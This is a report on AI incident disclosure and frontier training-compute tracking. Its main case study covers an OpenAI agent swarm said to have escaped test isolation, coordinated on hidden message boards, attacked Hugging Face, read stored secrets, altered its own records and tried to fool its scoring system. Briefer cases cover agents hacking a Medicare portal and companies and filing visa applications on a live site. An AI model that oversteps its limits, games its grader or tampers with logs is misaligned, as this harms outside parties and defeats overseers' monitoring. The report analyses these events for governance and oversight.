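# Disclosure of AI Incidents and Tracking of Frontier Training Compute as Governance Tools

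## What counts as an AI incident and how training compute is measured

Disclosure of AI incidents and tracking of training compute are two ways for people outside AI companies to learn about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Incident disclosure means a company reports when one of its systems causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. Compute tracking means the company states, or somebody else estimates, how many arithmetic operations went into training a model. Because compute is an input to training, this figure can exist before anything has gone wrong, and regulators treat it as a rough proxy for what the finished model may be able to do.

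A few companies hold nearly all the evidence about AI incidents and training compute. Developers keep the logs of what their models did in testing, and they know how many chips they trained them on and for how long. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) described an information deficit between industry and government, and noted that early drafts of the EU's AI Act had no provisions for the general-purpose models on which other products build. Much of that deficit remains. Despite a handful of reporting laws, companies largely decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* noted in September 2026 that the public had learned of recent cases only through independent research and through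 disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no independent technical mechanism in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom for checking the compute figures that developers report.

### Three kinds of incident

There is no agreed definition of an "AI incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, counts an event only if it caused injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or damaged property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Laws in California, New York and the EU use their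 own narrower terms to define what companies must report. Collections that use different definitions will include different events, so their totals are not comparable.

A broad definition of an AI incident covers any event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its operator's limits.

One kind of AI incident is harm to people or property. The Future Society (2026) cites companion chatbots, which have been involved in cases of teenage suicide. For property, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Harm can also come from a person misusing a system that works as designed, as in a $25.6 million fraud they also list.

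In a security breach, the AI system is itself the target. Examples include stealing a copy of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, hoping that an AI system reading the page will obey them.

A control incident is one that the AI system itself causes. The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). It appears there as "SI control incident" because the US government now writes "super intelligence" where most people write "AI". The guidance covers agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions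 that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes prompt injection. An incident can count even if no outsider is harmed.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such incident. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. No attacker was involved, and nobody had told the model to use the live site.

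A single event can be more than one kind of incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a control incident for OpenAI and a conventional cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, except that the intruders were AI agents. Control incidents don't always involve hacking. The federal guidance also mentions agents that make unauthorised payments, contact outside parties or move physical machinery.

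It is also unclear how to count incidents. The visa applications, for example, could count as one incident or as 20. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open questions. There is no agreed rule for when an incident begins and ends, or for whether a recurring failure counts once or each time. Until there is, a rise in the number of incidents may reflect little more than a change in how they are counted.

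### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Wei and Heim describe a sequence that starts with a hazard, which is a flaw in the system that has not yet been exposed to the outside world. Exposure turns the hazard into a situation, which may lead to an event that either causes harm or happens not to. In the visa case, the hazard was a test setup that let a model reach live websites, and the situation arose when the practice form failed to load.

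Wei and Heim's definition and the federal guidance would classify what came next differently. Wei and Heim sort events by their effects, and the visa applications seem to have caused no harm, so they would call the episode a near miss (which they count as a type of incident). Under the federal guidance it looks like a full control incident, because the model had already crossed a limit. A near miss under that guidance would be something like the same model trying to open the live form and being stopped by a network block. Such a near miss must involve "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, which leaves enough room for judgement that a company running thousands of agents could defend logging a great many blocked attempts or very few.

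Hoefer argues for collecting near misses because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. Other high-risk industries collect them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Public databases are a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database nominally covers near harms, yet Kolt and colleagues found in 2024 that it was limited to tangible harms from systems already in use. This is not very surprising, because such databases rely on press reports and public submissions, and a close call inside a laboratory has no victim to report it and usually gets no press coverage.

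The objection to a wider duty to report is that it means more work for companies and for the authorities that receive the reports, particularly if officials must read each one themselves.

### From an event to a shared lesson

Every reporting system depends on people to detect an event, classify it, report it, investigate it and share the findings. If one event in five were lost at each of these five steps, only about a third would complete them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

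Even the company that runs a model may not detect every incident involving it. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not come to light before. Automated monitors do most of the detection, but they miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents, so the figure is only an indirect guide to how often a monitor would miss an agent that oversteps its task. Making monitors more sensitive also creates more work, because a person needs to look at every alert.

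What happens after someone notices an event depends on how it is classified. A company must judge whether the event was an incident or a near miss, how severe it was, and whether the law requires a report. Reasonable people can disagree on these judgments, partly because some classification schemes sort events by cause and others by the resulting harm.

A report must then reach someone who can act on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the developers' industry body, stresses timely notice to the right actors, who vary with the danger. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies accountable. They note that one system seldom does both, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to volunteer what it knows.

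To reconstruct why an agent acted as it did, investigators need saved logs of its actions and of any changes to its instructions or permissions, as well as the company's internal record of who approved what. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not support this kind of tracing, especially where several agents interact, and that keeping users' data for this purpose raises privacy concerns.

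Sharing is the step that developers have the least natural incentive to take, because the benefit goes largely to competitors and the public. To address this, Kolt and colleagues proposed a reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. Commercially sensitive details about how a model was built would go only to government.

### Counting the operations in a training run

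Compute tracking involves no such chain, since there is no event to notice, but the number is hard to get right. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easily confused with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. Ansari explains that compute appeals to regulators because training needs chips and electricity, which are physical and therefore detectable, because governments can restrict access to the chips, and because the result is a number. Some laws therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

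There are two ways to arrive at the figure. One starts from the model. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. Together that makes 6:

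training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) trained on 5 × 10^13 tokens (50 trillion) therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Many large models send each token through only part of the network. For those, the calculation should use the number of parameters in use for each token, which can be far below the total.

The other way starts from the hardware:

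training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A training run might use 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Chips never run at their peak speed for long because they spend time waiting for data from one another. The fraction of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the total is 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

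Epoch AI, a research group, estimates training compute from public information. The first model it estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025.

The two counts need different facts, and different parties hold them.

| Quantity | Count that uses it | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Model | The developer |
| Training tokens | Model | The developer |
| Number of chips | Hardware | The developer, and the cloud provider if the developer rents |
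| Peak speed of each chip | Hardware | The chip maker, which usually publishes it |
| Utilisation | Hardware | The developer; others have to assume a value |
| Length of the run | Hardware | The developer, and the cloud provider from its billing records |

Only the developer can fill in every row. A cloud provider already records chip-hours, power draw and network traffic to bill its customers, and Ansari rates this as the most immediately available layer of monitoring. But these records cover only the provider's own machines, so no provider has a complete record if a developer owns its data centres or spreads the work over several providers.

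Chip sales figures help to bound how much training the world could do, but nobody can work out the compute used in a particular training run from them. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom, which supplies the chips called TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent their chips, so even ownership is an uncertain guide to how much compute a developer uses. The H100 contains counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest of the proposed on-chip meters against an operator determined to deceive.

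Where the facts for both methods are available, Epoch AI prefers to count from the model, because the hardware method usually involves a guess at utilisation. According to a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, utilisation varied by less than a factor of two among large training runs over six years. That variation still matters, since in the example above 30% utilisation would give 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and 50% would give 3.9 × 10^26. EU guidelines accept either method if the estimate falls within a 30% margin of error, according to the trade outlet PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A wrong guess at utilisation could use up most of that margin on its own. The two methods share no inputs, so an auditor with both sets of records could check one estimate against the other.

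### Training, post-training and inference

Both worked examples describe pre-training, the first large training run on text. Developers then do post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the parameters further. Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer a customer or to operate an agent.

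When the token count covers only the pre-training text, the usual formula leaves out post-training and inference. Inference is simple to add. It has no correction step, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the trillion-parameter model in the example would use as much compute on inference as on pre-training after processing 1.5 × 10^14 tokens. Post-training is harder to estimate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, which uses compute at the inference rate, and then learns from some of them, which uses compute at the training rate. Outsiders seldom know how many attempts there were. The hardware count can include all of this, but only if whoever does the counting knows which chips did the work and on which dates.

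Conventions differ on what counts toward a model's total training compute. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, in a separate column. The EU's total includes fine-tuning, along with pre-training and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The same model can therefore have two different but correct compute figures.

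The boundary between training and inference also matters for incidents. Agents act during inference, and the model that filed the visa applications was running a test at the time. But models also attempt tasks during reinforcement learning, so an agent can overstep its limits before training is finished. The federal guidance on control incidents therefore covers both training and evaluation.

A figure for one finished model also omits the experiments and abandoned runs that led up to it. Including them requires looking at all of a company's computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, from outside the companies, how much computing capacity five of the largest developers use for research, training and inference.

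## The OpenAI agent swarm of July 2026 and how it was disclosed

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful first case because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published, between 16 July and 26 August 2026, descriptions of the same few days. Several of the later accounts corrected earlier ones.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most its models could do. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

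OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them became a swarm, a group of agents that run at the same time and coordinate, whether or not anyone intended it. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) arrived at those counts after six days at OpenAI's offices and reported them in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents got past OpenAI's isolation, and some altered parts of the records of their own actions. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

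### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates before 16 July come from OpenAI's technical report, so the public learned the beginning of the story last.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet | One OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and a message board, and advise that the run can continue |
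| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service | Responders find that someone has taken control of the service, and rebuild it. Cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents in the new runs set up another message board | OpenAI lists no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects them and shuts them out, without knowing whose they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public learns that AI agents carried it out |
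| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI wants to know whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A second wave of agent activity sets off an alert at OpenAI | Responders stop the test but see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both conclude that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement | The public learns whose models they were |
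| 27–29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline and OpenAI updates its statement | The public learns more about the main model and about other affected services |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference | The audience learns that the message boards go back to May |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public learns of the warning signs and the size of the swarm |

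OpenAI staff had three warnings before the attack, and on 27 June they identified the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI has since conceded that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Responders found the damage to the internal service on 5 July. Whatever the law required at the time, a rule requiring OpenAI to report within 72 hours would have put a report before the authorities by 8 July, three days before the attack. But the report would probably have described a compromised server, because that is how the responders were treating the problem. An official who read it would have had little reason to ask about agents working together.

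### What each disclosure added or corrected

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous agent system, with more than 17,000 recorded events across a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model ran the agents, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Both guesses assume that an attacker chose a model and directed it at Hugging Face. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the breach only to an unnamed "AI agent framework". The public knew about the cyberattack but could not yet know that it was also a control incident.

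In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) supplied the missing half of the account by naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" and explaining that both had been taking a test. It did not give the number of agents or mention that they had communicated. It also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true but easy to misread, because the alert of 19 July concerned agents inside OpenAI's own systems and came six days after Hugging Face had shut out the attackers. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face only on the following day, 20 July.

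Elastic, a security software company, dates Hugging Face's technical timeline to 27 July. On 28 July OpenAI corrected its description of the main model, saying that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI said it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale.

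The Black Hat talk added both earlier and later events to the account. According to Wijk and colleagues' summary, OpenAI said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The technical report then gave details of some of that later activity. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a store that OpenAI kept with a cloud provider. One of the models active that day came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, although OpenAI called it a distinct model that it did not intend to release. In July, OpenAI had said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement remains accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it as reassurance about more than Hugging Face. The August reports also left gaps in the record.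 For example, the agents' use of a German wiki came to light later.

The two August reports disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI has maintained since July that they were trying to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think that most were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. They had an AI model classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as targeting the scoring system and about 30 as seeking the solutions or other agents' work. This is modest evidence, because the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully and say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The motive matters for prevention because a developer can protect solutions from theft by guarding them better, but agents trying to fool a scoring system may attack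 anything they think is connected to it, including, as here, a company that had no part in the scoring.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research is an AI safety research group. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August, for a total of six days. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, or around $300 for each transcript they had to analyse.

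The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal METR had made in late July for what a thorough investigation would need. The terms at OpenAI met part of that proposal.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
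| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| An answer on whether the agents would have done worse things | Nothing, because this was also out of scope |

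METR had also said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits the second description. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigators had seven questions to answer. OpenAI had asked them to add one of these, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent a repeat.

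The best part of the investigators' method is their check on whether they had enough data. During the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected. They drew random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could match only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then gave the investigators a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to a likely author.

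The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had altered some of their records, and until then they had been unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. OpenAI had originally planned for two days, and an account based only on those days would have missed one of the most important facts about the incident.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and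 deceptively. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

They also depended on OpenAI to do the work. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute and turned off safety filters that had interfered with the analysis. Safety filters had also hindered Hugging Face soon after the attack. Commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. An outside investigator who needs a developer's model to read the evidence cannot work independently of that developer in this way.

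OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the final text, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not describe. They stated that it had not, beyond what the text notes.

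Critics thought these terms were far too restrictive. They objected to the size of the team and to the use of a model that had been involved in the incident. Some would not call the work independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite anyone next time, and would still get credit for openness. One suggested a law requiring companies to admit investigators after any sufficiently serious incident.

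The narrow range of dates seems the most serious of these problems, because the public has only OpenAI's account of the behaviour's origins in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The lack of a fee matters less than it may seem, because METR probably values its future access more than a payment.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This compromise is reasonable if the alternative is no outside investigation. OpenAI let them back in twice, and the second return exposed facts that reflected badly on the company. But a voluntary arrangement works only with companies willing to be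 examined, and a company with more to hide could decline.

### Counting, logging and attributing a swarm

Under the federal definition of a control incident, the swarm could count as a single incident, however many agents took part. Counting each agent on the message board as an incident would give about 1,200, and counting only those that joined the attack would give 700. Neither figure would be much use in a database, because this event would outweigh all the others. It seems better to record one incident and list the number of agents, the outside parties affected and the dates separately.

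The dates are harder to settle than the number. OpenAI treats the events of May and June as background, and the activity of 19 July as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents active on 19 July included a different model that built on what earlier agents had left behind. The events could therefore count as one long incident if grouped by chain of causes, or as several if grouped by victim or model.

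How prompt OpenAI appears to have been depends on which event the delay is measured from. It went public one day after it realised that its agents were probably responsible, ten days after the attack began, and 56 days after one of its teams first saw agents using a message board. A rule that sets a reporting deadline therefore needs to specify which of these events the deadline is counted from.

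Most logging systems keep a separate record for each agent, which makes coordination between agents hard to see. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. The log of any one of them would show an agent carrying out a peer's request, with little sign of how many others had received similar requests. The messages on the message board were so terse that the investigators struggled to understand them without seeing what the sender had been doing. They could reconstruct the larger projects only by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

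The assignments also make the word "uninstructed" in the federal definition harder to apply. When an agent follows another agent's orders, its action still qualifies as uninstructed because neither the operator nor an attacker gave those orders. But an investigator who has only that agent's log might classify the action as ordinary delegated work.

Monitoring the agents' written reasoning may be more promising. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not test this claim. It is plausible for this swarm, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But a search of all the transcripts found that three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

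Attribution was difficult because each company could see only its own side of the attack. Hugging Face could not tell who was running it, and OpenAI did not know whom its agents had attacked. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had come across the address of an OpenAI server. Neither company had enough evidence on its own to connect the agents to the attack. Both were willing to talk and already had a business relationship, but a smaller victim might not have known whom to contact.

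The agents chose their own names, and any agent could post under any name. One admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Some then began to sign their messages so that others could verify the sender, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could eventually link almost any message to its author, but only because they had nearly all the transcripts. Knowing which agent wrote a message hardly matters for legal responsibility, since OpenAI operated all the agents, but it does matter for prevention. A developer would want to know whether a few coordinators led the attack or whether most agents would have joined whatever was under way.

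The agents could alter the record, so it is unclear how far it can be trusted. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and expect the true share to be somewhat higher. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scoring system, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to fool humans in this way. The investigators argue that more ambitious tampering would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind, and they found none. This argument is sensible, but it relies on the same imperfect AI readers.

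The evidence from the message board is a little less certain. The investigators worked from a copy that OpenAI made on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough control over the system holding the board to delete or edit messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done this on a scale that mattered, but they had no transcripts from that day to check.

OpenAI said in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different set of logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Investigators of a future swarm would have more reliable evidence if a record were kept somewhere the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's log of the attack is the closest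 to such a record in this case, though it covers only what the agents did on its side.

### What a regulator could have learned from a compute figure

OpenAI has not published the training compute of the model that drove the attack. It describes the model as "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol", both in the technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, its summary for general readers. "Scale" could mean parameter count, training compute or, loosely, both.

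If it means training compute, and a regulator had received exact figures for both models in June, the most useful information would have been that the internal model existed. The public did not know that OpenAI had a second model of roughly this size, and an official could have asked what the company was using it for. This would have required a reporting rule that covers models a company never releases.

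The internal model differed from the other in its training, which OpenAI had designed to encourage persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the model had probed its surroundings for unintended tools increasingly often as training went on. Training compute would be the same whether the training steps had taught the model to respect its limits or to look for ways around them, so the compute figures would not have shown that the internal model was the more worrying of the two.

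After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. Changing these does not affect the model's training compute.

Inference compute is more relevant to the events of July than training compute. OpenAI said that the agents used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to get access to the internet, and the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. But a regulator watching the total would have seen a company running a large and expensive test, which is what OpenAI believed it was doing. To notice anything wrong, someone would have needed to know what the agents were using the compute for.

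## Incidents reported late or found by outsiders

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems within three days of shutting the agents out. Other AI incidents of 2026 took much longer to become public. Most happened between May and August, and the public heard about them in September and October, often from someone other than the company responsible.

This section compares six cases. In May and June, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to share tips on cheating in their tests, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026). In June, another OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a hacking test run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's models filed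 the 20 incomplete visa applications and also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Most recently, in October, agents in a test involving Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

### Dates and lags

A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident (2026) | Happened | Company detected it | Company told those affected or a government | Public learned |
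|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | May and June | Some weeks before 5 September | Report to the EU, by 7 September | 4 September |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July, from Irregular | — | 18 September |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | — | By 9 October | 9 October |
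| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |
| Epoch AI's website (Trajectory Labs) | October | — | — | Later, from Epoch AI |

The Medicare dates are the most certain, because they come from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) lists them in order. The exact day of the police tip is less certain, because it comes from a local television report cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The division of the visa applications between May and August comes from *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026).

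The next table gives the lags in days. Where only the month is known, it shows the shortest and longest possible lags. "Late" in a month means the 21st or after.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Event to public | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | — | — | 66–126 | Classification |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 | At least 29 | 97 | Detection, then the decision to tell |
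| Three companies | 51–91 | — | 110–140 | Detection, then the decision to tell the public |
| Visa applications | — | — | 131–161 for the first, 39–69 for the rest | Probably detection |
| False police tip | 65–74 | Less than three weeks | 83 | Detection |
| Epoch AI's website | — | — | — | Unclear |

### Slow detection

In the two cases with the most complete dates, most of the delay probably came before the company knew about the incident. Anthropic took 65 to 74 days to detect the false tip, which became public on day 83. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, which became public on day 97.

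A reporting deadline that starts at detection would not shorten the delay before detection. Suppose OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, within 15 days of detecting the breach. Counting from 12 August, the agency would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did but still 69 days after the breach.

Detection can be slow partly because the people running a test may believe that the model can't reach anything real. Irregular said that Gemini had internet access by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the test asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. A monitor looking for disobedience might find little to flag in such a case, since the transcript would show a model carrying out its assignment. Gemini did stop once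 it identified the companies as real.

Anthropic had a similar problem. Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four runs.

These mix-ups do not clearly fit the federal definition of a control incident, because the operators did instruct the models to hack something. They had not authorised hacking the real target, which a human mistake exposed. The mix-ups clearly count as AI incidents in the broader sense.

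The visa applications suggest that slow detection also lets failures recur. After the first application in May, the same failure happened 19 more times in August. Either nobody noticed the first one, or somebody noticed and did not fix the test. The first explanation seems more likely, given how long Anthropic took to find the police tip.

The companies found many of these incidents later, by searching old records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them "critical". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company discovered and disclosed those two only months after they happened.

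### What outsiders could find

Outside researchers found the wiki activity because the agents had left it in plain view. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, which went unnoticed until late August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The site had so little traffic that hardly anyone was there to notice the edits.

On 30 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported further activity in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. They had traced it through two public services, a Portuguese web archive and a site that scans web addresses. Agents had probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. The researchers also found two crude hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education site and one against Canada's national library and archive.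 Both failed, and the researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

This kind of research is a useful check on companies, but it works only when agents leave traces on services that outsiders can search. The evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's records and on a government server. Services Australia could in principle have spotted the intrusion itself, but it learned about the breach from OpenAI.

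Epoch AI was both the target of these incidents and the source of the public account. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three separate events in October and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Because Epoch AI studies AI, it was unusually well placed to recognise what was happening and publish it. A small business would probably have noticed only some odd traffic.

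The cases involving Irregular and Trajectory Labs also add outside evaluators to the reporting chain. An evaluator that runs a test may know of an incident before the developer does. Irregular says it notified the relevant labs in late July. A reporting duty that applies only to developers would set no deadline for evaluators.

### The wiki and the question of classification

It is still unclear when OpenAI first knew about the wiki. Reuters broke the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day without saying when it had found out. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew weeks earlier. The same article credits outside researchers with the discovery. Both claims could be true if OpenAI found the activity separately and did not disclose it.

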